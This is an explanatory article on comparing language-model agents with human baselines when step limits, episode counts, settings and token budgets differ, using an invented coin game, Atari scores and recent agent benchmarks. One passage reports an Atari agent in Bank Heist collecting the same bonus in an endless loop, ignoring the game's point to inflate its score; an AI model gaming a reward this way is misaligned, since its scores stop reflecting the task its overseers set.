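# Comparing language-model agents with human baselines when step limits and episode counts differ

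## What a human baseline is and what a comparison with it assumes

A human baseline is a score that people obtained on a task and that researchers use as the reference for a machine's score on the same task or a similar one. Claims that an AI system performs at, above or below "human level" rest on such baselines. Many of these claims now concern language-model agents, which are language models that act in an environment repeatedly and see the result of each action before choosing the next. The human score beside an agent's score in a results table often comes from an earlier publication by other researchers, who sometimes collected it for another purpose and under conditions that the newer experiment may not share. When the conditions differ, the gap between the two scores reflects differences in both skill and procedure, and readers can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

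### One small game

In Coin House, an invented game, ten coins are hidden in a house of twenty rooms. The player reads a description of the current room, types one action (such as "go north", "open the chest" or "take the coin"), reads what happened, and types another. Each action is one step. Thinking between actions does not count as a step, however long it is.

An episode is one attempt. It starts in the entrance hall and ends in success when the player holds all ten coins, or in failure when the player falls through the trapdoor in the cellar. If neither happens, it ends at the step limit, the most steps the experimenter allows in one episode. (Some papers call this the evaluation horizon.) The episode count is the number of episodes the experimenter uses to compute the reported score. Settings are everything else that can differ between two experiments: the instructions, the starting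 room, and whether the player gets a map, a notepad, practice beforehand, or a second try after the trapdoor.

Suppose a player, Mira, plays five episodes with a limit of 100 steps, and the experimenter also records how many coins she has at step 50.

| Step limit | Coins in the five episodes | Mean | Best | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 | 4 | 6 | 0% |
| 100 | 4, 4, 5, 7, 10 | 6 | 10 | 20% |

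An experimenter could honestly report Mira's afternoon of play as a score of 4, 6 or 10 coins, or as a success rate of 0% or 20%. A score therefore depends on both the player and the procedure, which includes the step limit, the number of episodes, the settings, and the statistic computed from the episodes.

Real people's scores also depend on the procedure, as Mira's do. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked participants questions about images. This task has no steps or episodes, but an experimenter can control its settings tightly. In one condition, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. In the other, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Accuracy on the same questions was 66.9% in the first condition and 81.0% in the second. Of the twenty AI models that also answered the questions, thirteen beat the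 people in the first condition and six beat those in the second, with no change to the models.

Readers can rarely check what kind of people a human baseline measured. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks (standard test sets) for questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit for its human participants. They point out that this is a gap in documentation, since the original studies may have been careful even though nobody can recover their procedures from the reports.

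### What subtraction measures

Write S(player, limit) for the mean number of coins. Suppose a paper takes Mira's published 6 coins, from 100 steps, and sets it beside an agent's 3 coins, from 50 steps. The gap is 3 coins. Since Mira collects 4 coins in 50 steps, it splits like this:

S(Mira, 100) − S(agent, 50) = [S(Mira, 50) − S(agent, 50)] + [S(Mira, 100) − S(Mira, 50)]

3 = 1 + 2

On this account one coin of the gap reflects a difference in play and two reflect the longer limit. But there is another way to split it. Suppose that somebody runs the agent for 100 steps and that it hardly improves, to 3.2 coins, because it keeps searching the same four rooms. Then:

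S(Mira, 100) − S(agent, 50) = [S(Mira, 100) − S(agent, 100)] + [S(agent, 100) − S(agent, 50)]

3 = 2.8 + 0.2

Now nearly the whole gap is a difference in play. Both calculations are correct. Mira is one coin better over a short episode and almost three coins better over a long one, so the size of the skill gap depends on the procedure. A reader who has only the published 6 and the new 3 cannot work out either split, because each needs a number that nobody measured.

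Subtracting one score from the other therefore measures a difference in skill only if people and agents face the same limits, episode counts, scoring rule and settings, except where the paper states an exception. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems against people, recommends much of this by giving both the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools. Even then, the result applies only to that procedure, and chance adds some noise when there are few episodes.

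### The human-normalised score

Coins, points and laps do not add up across games, so researchers often convert each score to a percentage of the human one. The usual formula subtracts random play first, since a player who presses buttons blindly still scores something in many games:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) presents DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. It reports DQN's performance on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional human games tester is 100%.

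Suppose random play collects 1 coin in Coin House. With Mira's 6 coins as the human baseline, the agent's 3 coins give a score of (3 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 40%, and a stronger agent with 4.5 coins scores 70%. If the baseline is instead the 4 coins that Mira collects in 50 steps, the agents' own limit, the scores rise to 67% and 117%, which makes the stronger agent "superhuman" although neither agent has collected more coins.

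If the human figure should have been h′ and the paper used h, then every agent's percentage on that game is off by the same factor, (h − random) / (h′ − random), which is 5/3 in the example. A human figure that is too high makes every agent look worse, and one that is too low makes them all look better. The same error in the human figure has a larger effect when that figure is close to the random score. The random score also depends on how it was measured, and a longer limit can raise it too.

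On a single game, a wrong human figure rescales every agent's score by the same factor, so it cannot change their order. It can change the order when scores are averaged over several games. Suppose random play scores 0 in two games and the human figure is 10 in both. Agent A scores 6 and 3, for an average of 45%, and agent B scores 3 and 5, for 40%. If the human figure in the second game should have been 5, the averages become 60% for A and 65% for B, and the ranking flips. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) divides by the median human score without subtracting random play, then takes a geometric mean across games. With this method, a wrong human figure in one game multiplies every agent's overall score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, except where a score hits the paper's upper or lower cap. The error can still distort the percentage of human performance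 reported for the best model.

The choice of human can determine whether an agent scores above or below the baseline. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one novice and one expert on its 170 browser-game tasks. The novice completed 55.3% of the tasks and the expert 77.1%. When Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) later ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks in *VISTA*, it averaged 63.3% over three runs, which is 115% of the novice's score and 82% of the expert's. Han and colleagues state that they compare their agent with the novice.

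Comparisons between human baselines can also mislead when the players differ in skill. In *Game2Player* (2026), 15 first-time players reached 51.8% success on a new set of games called PlayerBench. The paper contrasts this with 77.1% on GameWorld as evidence that PlayerBench is harder, but the GameWorld figure comes from a practised expert. The GameWorld novice's success rate was only 3.5 points higher than that of the first-time players, compared with 25.3 points for the expert. On the measure that gives credit for partial progress, the first-time players on PlayerBench scored higher than the GameWorld novice, 69.4% against 64.1%. The human results are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear that PlayerBench is harder, though it may well be, since all but one of the models tested on both benchmarks scored lower on it.

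The difference is even larger on Atari. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on the usual scale and found a median of about 4,400%, compared with 200% for the agent Rainbow.

### Why the procedures drift apart

Few people set out to compare a long human episode with a short agent one. It happens because authors economise twice, in different places.

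Collecting a human baseline takes time and money. Ying and colleagues had 106 participants play ten games each for two minutes a game. This took about 35 hours of play, not counting recruiting or briefing, and produced roughly ten short attempts at each of their 100 games. Longer tasks require much more time per attempt. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours, so a single task could take a full working day of human time. For *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, seven participants covered a random 30 of the 130 tasks.

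Reusing published human results avoids the cost of testing people. Most of the human baselines in *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, come from participant data released by the original researchers (24 of the 31 at the benchmark's second level). The paper lists how its version of each task differs from the source study and describes a plan to address this by collecting new human data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) altered several Atari games but used human scores from the unaltered ones, assuming that the changes barely affected difficulty. It acknowledges that testing people on the altered games would be the correct approach.

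There is still a reasonable argument for reusing a human baseline, because readers can compare agents across papers and years if every paper divides by the same human figure. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses human scores from 2015 as fixed reference values for this reason. Even if a fixed reference is wrong, it works for ranking agents on one game because the error is common to all of them. The error does matter when a reader takes the 100% mark as a measure of how well people play.

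Agents are costly in a different way, because every step takes at least one paid call to a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the games in BALROG, a suite for testing language models, take many steps, and that each step needs a call, often with a long prompt. For text games, *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) reports a cost of $4 to $6 for a run of 1,000 steps with a small, cheap model. At $5 per 1,000 steps, twenty episodes of 10,000 steps for each of six agents would cost $6,000. This assumes a constant price per step, which fails when the prompt includes the whole history and so gets longer at every step. Larger models cost more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total for 242 agent runs at about $46,000, or $190 a run.

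So researchers lower the step limit, run fewer episodes, or both, and some explain why. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) stops each episode of a text-based navigation game after 30 model calls, on the grounds that further calls would raise the cost without improving the success rate much. This is a good reason to use the limit when comparing agents with one another, but not when comparing them with a human score from a longer episode, because an agent's lack of improvement after call 30 doesn't show how well a person would have done by that point.

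The mismatch arises because the human score comes from the procedure that the original study could fund, while the agent is tested with the procedure that the current budget allows. The difference does not always favor the humans. Ying and colleagues gave each person one episode per game and each model three, and *CogArena* switched off response deadlines for its agents.

### Three questions that sound alike

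"Is the agent better than people?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for different numbers.

A comparison with a human baseline may measure who scores higher under the same limits. GameWorld allows this because its two human players had the same 100 actions per task as the agents. Comparing Mira's 4 coins with the agent's 3, both from 50 steps, would be another example.

A comparison may ask who does better with equal resources, and then somebody has to choose which resource to equalize. In AI GameStore, people and models each had 120 seconds of game time. But the game paused every second while the model worked out its next moves, so the models took 12 to 18 times as long as the people in real time. Equalizing game time, real time or money spent could give three different answers.

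A comparison may instead test who can do the task at all. One success is enough to show that a player can, so the relevant result is Mira's best episode, with all ten coins, rather than her mean. It is much harder to show that a player can't, because a failure may come from the limits or the settings. Han and colleagues worked with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33 out of 100 on it with the organisers' harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and carries out its actions. With a different harness and looser limits, it scored 99.00.

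Which human result to use can depend just as heavily on the question being asked. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, treats human performance without a time limit as close to 100%, because human annotators supplied the reference answers. Five other annotators tried a sample of the tasks with 12 minutes per task, roughly the time the agents took, and completed none. The untimed figure is suitable for judging whether people can do these searches, while the timed result is suitable for comparing how much people and agents do in 12 minutes.

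Published baselines often establish whether people can do a task at all, and are later used to answer a different question. For V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. On a sample of its questions, Kang and colleagues measured human accuracy of at most 60.6% across four conditions, all of which used a fixed image size without zoom. They do not fault the original figure, which was meant to show that people could solve the task.

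## How a step limit changes a score

A longer step limit can raise a player's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on how the task awards points and how the player's episodes end, so no single factor converts scores from one limit to another.

### Points that build up over time

In many games, a player who stays alive keeps scoring. A player who earns r points a minute and survives until a limit of H minutes scores about r × H, so a limit six times as long yields six times the score. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* gives Atlantis and Enduro as examples, because good agents never lose in those games.

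Extra time can't raise a player's score after the game ends. Suppose two players both earn 100 points a minute, but one always loses after three minutes and the other never loses. They score 300 and 500 under a five-minute limit, and 300 and 3,000 under a 30-minute limit. Lengthening the limit therefore shifts the score from mostly rewarding fast scoring to mostly rewarding survival.

A longer limit can also lower a score. In Pitfall!, random exploration loses more points than it gains, and agents tend to learn to do nothing. Other tasks require the player to survive until the limit, so every additional step is another chance to fail. *V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents can learn games from demonstration videos, includes some tasks of this kind.

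### Goals that take many steps

When the task is to reach a goal, the useful quantity is the share of episodes that a player solves within H steps:

F(H) = (episodes solved within H steps) / (all episodes)

If the player ignores the limit, F(H) never falls as H grows. It is zero when H is less than the length of the shortest solution. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports that a player of Private Eye, an Atari detective game, needs about 600 correct decisions to get the gun. With a limit of 500 decisions, an expert and a player who presses buttons at random would both score 0% on that goal.

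Two players' curves can cross. Suppose an agent and a person each play ten episodes of an easier Coin House with only three coins. The agent succeeds at steps 20, 25, 30 and 40, and falls through the trapdoor in the other six episodes. The person succeeds at steps 45, 60, 70, 80, 90, 110 and 130, and is still searching at step 200 in the other three.

| Step limit H | Agent's F(H) | Person's F(H) |
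|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 0% |
| 50 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 40% | 50% |
| 200 | 40% | 70% |

The agent wins at any limit from 20 to 79 steps, the two tie from 80 to 89, and the person wins from 90 onwards. Suppose a paper compares the agent's 40% at 50 steps with the person's published 70% at 200 steps and reports a human lead of 30 points. That happens to be the correct gap at 200 steps, because the agent gains nothing after step 40. But at 50 steps, the limit the paper used for the agent, the agent leads by 30 points.

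An experimenter who records when each success happened can calculate F(H) for every shorter limit from one set of long episodes, but only if the player would have acted the same way under the shorter limit. Fan and colleagues state the maximum number of steps in the agent's first prompt, and a player who knows only a few steps remain may well take more risks.

### Episodes that the limit cuts off

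A censored episode is one that the limit cuts off before its outcome is known. The usual success rate counts it as a failure. At a limit of 100 steps, the person in the example has five successes and five censored episodes, for a rate of 50%, even though two of the censored episodes would have succeeded soon afterwards.

If s of N episodes succeed and c are censored, the share that would eventually succeed without a limit is between s/N and (s + c)/N. For the person at 100 steps, that range is 50% to 100%. The agent has no censored episodes, since all its failures ended in the cellar, so its share would stay at 40% without a limit. A results table that lists only the success rates, 50% and 40%, omits this difference in uncertainty.

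No such upper bound exists for points. An episode that the limit stops at 500 points could have ended at 510 or at 50,000.

### Ceilings where good players tie

Once every strong player survives to the limit, the score can no longer be used to tell which is better. Ape-X, Rainbow and IQN, three agents that learned Atari games by trial and error, have almost the same published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, this is because all three reach the 30-minute limit after scoring about as many points as possible in that time. The remaining differences are minor and don't reflect the quality of the algorithms. As agents improve, their scores converge in this way in more games.

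Removing the step limit doesn't remove every ceiling on the score, because some come from the game itself. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced the Google DeepMind program MuZero, lists 999,977 points for MuZero in Seaquest and 999,997 for an earlier agent called R2D2. The game probably caps the score, since two different programs are unlikely to stop just below a million by coincidence. In Asterix, Defender and Video Pinball, the emulator (the software that imitates the console) subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million, so a stronger agent can finish with fewer points than a weaker one.

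### Five minutes against thirty on Atari

The Atari scores used to judge DQN and its successors show the effect of raising the limit for only one side. By the usual account, the professional games tester who set the 2015 human scores practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. DQN's test episodes had the same limit, so the original comparison was fair in this respect.

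Researchers soon let agents play for longer. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) allowed up to 108,000 frames per episode in one of their two tests (30 minutes at the console's 60 frames a second). A few months later, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reported results for episodes of up to 30 minutes, including 911,091 points in Atlantis for its best agent. MuZero's episodes had the same limit in 2019, and so did those in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), where an improved MuZero reached a median human-normalised score of 1,006%.

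The human scores stayed the same when the limit changed. The MuZero paper gives human scores of 742 for Assault, 42,055 for Seaquest and 4,753 for Montezuma's Revenge, the same values Wang and colleagues published four years earlier. Some of the human scores may differ from those in the original DQN study, so the five-minute limit probably, but not certainly, applies to all of them.

To see how much this could matter, take a game where points build up steadily and suppose that the human was still playing when the five minutes ran out. An agent with exactly the same skill then plays for 30 minutes. If both earn r points a minute and random play scores b in total, the agent's human-normalised score is:

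100% × (30r − b) / (5r − b)

With b = 0 this is 600%, even though the player is no better than the human. A higher random score inflates the percentage further. In Atlantis, the human score is 29,028 and the random score is 12,850. A player who kept up the human's rate for 30 minutes would collect about 174,000 points, which the formula would convert to 997%.

These calculations assume that the limit ended the human's episodes. If the human usually lost after three minutes, a longer limit would have added nothing, and 100% would be the right score for an equally skilled agent. The average alone doesn't show how many human episodes reached the limit. For an agent as skilled as the human and scoring at a steady rate, the inflation in each game could be anywhere from nothing to the full amount, so dividing all the published percentages by six would be a mistake.

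### What changing the limit did to Rainbow

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* measured the effect of the limit across all the games. It tested Rainbow, which combines DQN with six later improvements, and Rainbow-IQN, a new variant. It reported scores on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%.

| Limit per episode | Rainbow: median | Rainbow: mean | Rainbow: games above the record | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow-IQN: mean | Rainbow-IQN: games above the record |
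|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Rainbow's median score was a fifth higher with no limit than with a five-minute limit, and its mean was about two thirds higher. The mean rose more because a large share of it comes from a few games that the agent can keep playing almost indefinitely. In games that never end, the paper had to cap the score at 200% of the record, so the mean without a limit depends partly on that choice. The effect on a typical game was much smaller than the sixfold effect in Atlantis.

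The limit's effect on scores was large enough to hide the paper's improvement. Rainbow-IQN beats Rainbow at every limit, but its median at five minutes is the same as Rainbow's at 30 minutes. Anyone who compared those two published numbers would conclude that the new method had achieved nothing on a typical game. The most extreme difference was in Asteroids, where all five Rainbow-IQN training runs produced an agent that never lost, and none of Rainbow's did.

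Other settings also affected scores. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that researchers ended episodes differently, gave agents different information and summarised scores in different ways. Researchers often ignored these differences when comparing results, partly because rerunning older methods takes a lot of computing. The paper's recommendations include making the emulator repeat the previous action at random, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence, and not telling the agent when it has lost a life.

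With these recommended settings and all 18 possible actions available to the agent, Rainbow's median score at the 30-minute limit was 2.61%, compared with 4.20% in the original Rainbow results. The mean fell from 24.10% to 17.09%, and the agent beat the record in one game instead of two. These settings changed the median over three times as much as raising the limit from five minutes to no limit did, but they changed the mean less than the limit did.

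Part of that drop may come from how the experimenters chose the scores to report. *Rainbow* (2017) took the version of the agent that scored highest during training and averaged its scores over 200 test episodes. The later experiment averaged scores over 100 consecutive training episodes at fixed points in training. It also trained only once on most games, though results varied little on the 14 games with five runs. The comparison between time limits is more reliable, since the experimenters recorded the five-minute and 30-minute scores during the same training.

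### Ending only the episodes that are stuck

The world records take hours of play, so an agent limited to 30 minutes could not match many of them, however well it played. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* therefore argues against any limit on episode length. In practice, some limit is still necessary because a bug in the emulator can freeze BattleZone in a state where more than 20 hours of random actions neither earn a point nor end the game.

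The paper's solution is to end an episode after five minutes without any reward. A player who keeps scoring can continue, up to a safety limit of 100 hours. This makes the agents' time limits comparable to those of the record holders, although a world record is still the best result of many attempts by many people.

However, the rule doesn't stop an agent that repeats a small reward forever. In Bank Heist, the agent learned to collect the same bonus over and over until time ran out, and such a loop runs longer without a limit. Machado and colleagues had warned about these loops, where an agent's score keeps rising while it ignores what a human player would see as the point of the game.

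The rule is also too expensive to apply to most language-model agents. Atari agents usually make 15 decisions a second, so 100 hours of play would take 5.4 million steps. At $5 per 1,000 steps, the price used earlier for text games, one such episode would cost $27,000. A 30-minute episode would take 27,000 steps and cost $135.

### The same human scores in 2026

Lintunen and Machado published their Atari results in October 2026, using episodes of up to 30 minutes. Their human scores come from the MuZero paper and match the values that Wang and colleagues printed in 2015. Machado is the first author of the 2017 paper on inconsistent procedures, and the new study follows that paper's advice to repeat actions at random, use the full set of actions and hide lost lives from the agent.

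Their agent, Wayfarer, has a median human-normalised score of 69% on ten difficult games. How much the old limit distorts this score depends on the game. It should hardly matter in Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road as often as possible before the game's own clock runs out. It could matter in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game where Wayfarer's average of 4,187 points is 88% of the human figure. A person who was still finding new rooms after five minutes would have scored more in 30 minutes, which would lower Wayfarer's percentage.

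This affects the comparison with people much more than the comparison between agents. Lintunen and Machado use the human figures mainly to put ten games on one scale, so that they can compare Wayfarer with Rainbow, IQN and DreamerV3. But a wrong human figure can still change how the agents rank when their scores are averaged over games, as in the earlier two-game example.

### Shorter episodes for language-model agents

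Language-model agents often face the opposite mismatch, because their steps are expensive. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns 23 Atari games into text and presents them as tasks of up to 100,000 steps. In their experiments, the researchers stopped each episode after 1,000 steps to save money. At their rate of about five descriptions a second, 1,000 steps is a little over three minutes of play.

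They tested three small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) using several kinds of prompt. The agents scored below 10% of human level in more than 90% of the scenarios. The best agent came close to the human score or slightly exceeded it in only two scenarios.

How much of this gap the step limit could explain depends on how long the people played, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing that. Suppose points build up steadily and the agent plays exactly as well as the human. If the human score came from five minutes of play, 1,000 steps would give the agent about 67% of it, so the limit couldn't account for scores below 10%. If the human score came from 30 minutes, the agent would get only about 11%, and the limit could account for most of the gap. In games where the first points come late, even a small difference in limits could leave an equally skilled agent with no points.

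Li and colleagues conclude that current language models lack what they need to make coherent decisions over tens of thousands of steps. Their experiments can't support this, since no episode lasted longer than 1,000 steps. The agents' poor play within those 1,000 steps does make success over longer episodes seem unlikely for these particular models, which were small even by 2025 standards. Testing the claim directly would have taken far more computing. The experiments already took about 820,000 minutes on A100 processors, and 100 times as many steps would take roughly 156 processor-years if the time grew in proportion.

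Short limits are common elsewhere too. Li and colleagues surveyed 163 agent benchmarks and found that web and software tasks typically involve fewer than 50 steps. Only four of the benchmarks reach 100,000 steps.

The step limit affects scores even at this smaller scale. On OSWorld, a set of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, the published human success rate is about 72%. In early 2025, the developers of an agent called UI-TARS reported that it completed 22.7% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 24.6% with a limit of 50. With the same limits, Anthropic's Claude completed 14.9% and 22.0%. The longer limit cut UI-TARS's lead from 7.8 points to 2.6, while the human success rate used for comparison stayed the same. Newer agents score far higher, so these results are useful only as an example of the limit's effect.

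### How to tell whether a limit matters

The quickest way to check how much a step limit affects a score is to measure the share of episodes that are censored, meaning they reach the limit without success. If 3% of an agent's episodes are censored, a longer limit could raise its success rate by at most 3 percentage points, provided that the agent plays the same way. If 60% are censored, the success rate depends mostly on the limit.

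Fan and colleagues report the data needed for this check. Their tasks allow 16 to 150 decisions. The researchers count timeouts (reaching the limit before passing) separately from invalid actions, exceeding the model's token limit and ending early for other reasons. Three people played each game under the same conditions as the agents, with the same demonstration videos. The people passed 91% of the time, and the best model, ByteDance's Seed-2.1-Pro, passed 58%.

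The pass rates alone bound the effect of the step limit. A timeout counts as a failure, so at most 9% of the human attempts and 42% of the model's can have timed out. More steps would therefore make little difference to the human result, but in principle they could close the whole 33-point gap.

Other evidence from the same study makes that unlikely. Fan and colleagues used another model to look for the earliest serious mistake in each of Seed-2.1-Pro's attempts. It attributed 27.6% of them to misreading the current situation, 21.5% to poor planning and 10.8% to misunderstanding the demonstration. More steps don't correct such mistakes by themselves, but they might give the agent time to recover, so the share of timeouts remains the better guide to how much the limit could matter.

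The limits in V-ICAL Bench were also realistic for a skilled player. An expert played every task from its starting point to make sure it could be completed within the limit. The designers dropped games, or started them at a later point, if nothing important happened for the first 50 or so decisions. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means we can learn little from the results about tasks that require long preparation.

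If many episodes are censored, an experimenter can next check whether the curve has flattened. In the Coin House example, the agent's F(H) is 40% at both 100 and 200 steps, while the person's rises from 50% to 70%, so a longer limit would probably help the person more. For games with points, the experimenter can check what share of the points came in the last quarter of the allowed time. If the share is about a quarter, the score is still growing at about its average rate.

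A flat curve is weaker evidence than a low share of censored episodes. In Private Eye, a player could go 500 decisions without reaching the gun and then get it soon afterwards, so a curve that stopped at 500 would look flat at zero. A flat curve is convincing when few players are still playing, or when other players have played for longer and nothing new happened.

### Estimating what the limit hid

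Methods from medical statistics can recover some of the missing information. Doctors face the same problem when a study ends before every patient has recovered. The standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works out the share of episodes still unsolved after H steps by multiplying together the chances of staying unsolved at each earlier step:

U(H) = product of (1 − dₜ / nₜ) over all steps t up to H

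F(H) = 1 − U(H)

Here nₜ is the number of episodes still running just before step t, and dₜ is the number solved at that step. An episode cut off by the limit counts towards nₜ only until the cutoff.

This is useful when episodes had different limits. Suppose an agent plays ten episodes with a limit of 50 steps and ten with a limit of 100. It solves two from each group by step 50, and four of the remaining eight in the second group by step 100. Pooling the results gives 8 out of 20, or 40%, which isn't the success rate for either limit. The estimate instead multiplies the 80% share unsolved at step 50 by the 50% chance of staying unsolved from there to step 100, so U(100) is 40% and F(100) is 60%.

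If every episode had the same step limit, the method gives the ordinary success rate at that limit and no estimate for higher limits. Estimating success at higher limits requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. A constant chance of success per step, for example, is a poor assumption for an agent that keeps searching the same four rooms.

The method also gives a wrong estimate if it treats a final failure as a cut-off. Suppose that five of ten episodes end with a fall into the cellar at step 20, and that the agent solves four of the other five by step 100. If the analyst removes the five failed episodes as censored, as though those games could have continued, the estimate is 80%, but the actual success rate is 40%. The analyst must keep the failed episodes in nₜ as attempts that can never succeed.

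A less visible problem is that the estimate assumes the episodes that were cut off would have done about as well as those that continued. This assumption fails when the reason for stopping is related to how well the attempt was going. For example, a confused agent may write longer and longer text until it hits a token cap. The episodes that continue are then the more promising ones, and the estimate comes out too high. Pooling different tasks can cause the same problem. Fan and colleagues set a separate limit for each task, so the episodes that continue past step 100 come from different games than those that stop at 30.

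All of these estimates require the length and outcome of each episode. Researchers can usually record both for their own agents with no extra effort. For an old human baseline, often only the published average remains, and researchers can't calculate from it how many people were still playing when their time ran out.

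## Human hours against agent steps and tokens

Step limits are easy to compare when people and agents play the same game one action at a time. But many newer tests limit people by hours and agents by steps, money or tokens. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.) Any such limit on an attempt is a budget, and there is no fixed rate for converting hours into steps, money or tokens.

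### Matching on steps, time, money or tokens

Agent steps don't convert to tokens at a fixed rate either. Suppose each step in Coin House adds 1,000 tokens to the record of the game, and the model rereads the whole record before every action. After n steps it has processed 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. That is 120,000 tokens for 15 steps and 465,000 for 30, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the tokens. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well models judge scientific ideas, raised its message limit from 15 to 30 or 50, and token use often grew faster than the limit.

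The price of a step or token varies too. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular gave agents unusually high token or turn limits for hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs of 1,000 turns cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

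Agents can be faster or slower than people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks the agents complete. But the models in AI GameStore were much slower than the people.

The choice of unit therefore affects who does better. Equal time favors the faster worker, and an agent's speed depends partly on which company's computers run the model. Equal step limits don't count thinking, which favors a player who deliberates at length before each action. With equal money, the amount of work each side can do depends on wages and token prices. If a person earns $60 an hour, $10 buys ten minutes of their work, so matching on money would compare that with an average run under AISI's 50-million-token limit. If token prices halved, the agent could use twice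 as many tokens while the person still had ten minutes. Equal tokens can only match agents with one another, because a person's thinking can't be counted in tokens.

The right unit of comparison depends on the purpose. An employer choosing between a contractor and an agent may care most about money, while someone defending a network may care how many hours an attack takes.

### From one million tokens to ten million

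How much a larger token budget helps depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on samples from five benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at every task in each of two conditions. In one, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct. In the other, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The models could keep submitting answers until they ran out of tokens or began to repeat themselves, and an attempt counted as a success if any answer was correct.

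The researchers then compared scores at the largest budget in common use with scores at their own, larger budget:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
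| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because with 12 tasks a single one is worth more than eight points.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports a larger effect: going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The two results are compatible because they start from different budgets. Some published tests of SWE-Bench Pro allow only about 473,000 tokens, and an agent with so few has much more to gain from extra tokens than one that has 16 million.

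The 25% is also probably a relative increase rather than 25 percentage points. For Humanity's Last Exam, AISI reports a rise of about 22% between 1 million and 5 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues measured only 11.9 points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million.

One advantage of a larger budget is that an agent can answer again, which a person who submits a single answer does not do. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the harness reported to the model whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't.

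On hacking tasks, agents kept benefiting from larger budgets for longer. AISI and Irregular found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain required twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

### Long tasks run out of tokens first

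AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person needs. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. If h is the human time, the tokens needed follow a power law:

tokens = c × hᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. Under a cap of B tokens, an agent can finish tasks that take a person up to (B/c)^(1/b) hours.

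Suppose b is 1, c is one million tokens per human hour, and a benchmark has four tasks that take people 1, 4, 10 and 20 hours. With a cap of 5 million tokens, an agent can finish only the two shortest and scores 50%, while people with unlimited time score 100%. If the agent could solve all four with enough tokens, the cap causes the whole 50-point gap. Something similar happened with The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

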